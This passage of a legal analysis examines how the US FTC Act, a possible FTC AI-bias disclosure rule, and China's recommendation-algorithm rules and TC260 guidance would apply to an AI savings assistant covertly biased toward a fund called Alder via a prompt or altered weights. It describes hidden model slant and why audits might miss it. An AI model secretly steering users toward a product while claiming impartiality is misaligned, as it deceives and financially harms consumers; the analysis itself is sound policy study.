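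### The US position

In the United States, the most relevant law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans deceptive business practices, including misleading omissions that matter to a consumer's choice. A savings app that promises impartial advice while secretly taking payment from Alder is a fairly clear example, whether the advice comes from a person, a prompt or altered weights. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that was itself deceived could still be liable for falsely promising impartiality. Investment advisers must also put their clients first.

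The FTC is also considering a rule that would make AI companies disclose when they have programmed political or ideological bias into their products, according to the newsletter The Gold Report. The proposal follows an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The newsletter is a weak source for the details, however, and the order asked the FTC for a policy statement, which would explain how existing law applies to AI, whereas a rule could create a new duty.

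Either would have limited reach here. A preference for Alder is commercial, not political. A company that hides the preference on purpose is unlikely to disclose it, although a clear disclosure rule could make the company easier to punish. A deceived company can't disclose a bias it doesn't know about. People are also likely to disagree about what counts as bias. The Gold Report says the FTC criticises Colorado's AI law for pushing companies to avoid discriminatory outcomes at the expense of accuracy. Supporters of such laws would say they correct a bias.

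### China's rules

China regulates consumer services more directly than published model weights. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid services from using algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. They also require companies to review their algorithms, data and results regularly. If the rules cover a savings assistant, the company deploying it must carry out these reviews even if it suspects nothing. The review requirement is therefore one of the few legal measures that could prompt a deceived deployer to look for a slant. However, the rules apply only to services in mainland China, and a routine review could easily miss a slight preference for one fund.

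Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, has recommendations for open-weight models. It recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell downloaders about the risks and their own responsibilities. This guidance could make a careful company more careful, but it isn't law, so someone who plans to deceive downloaders can ignore it.
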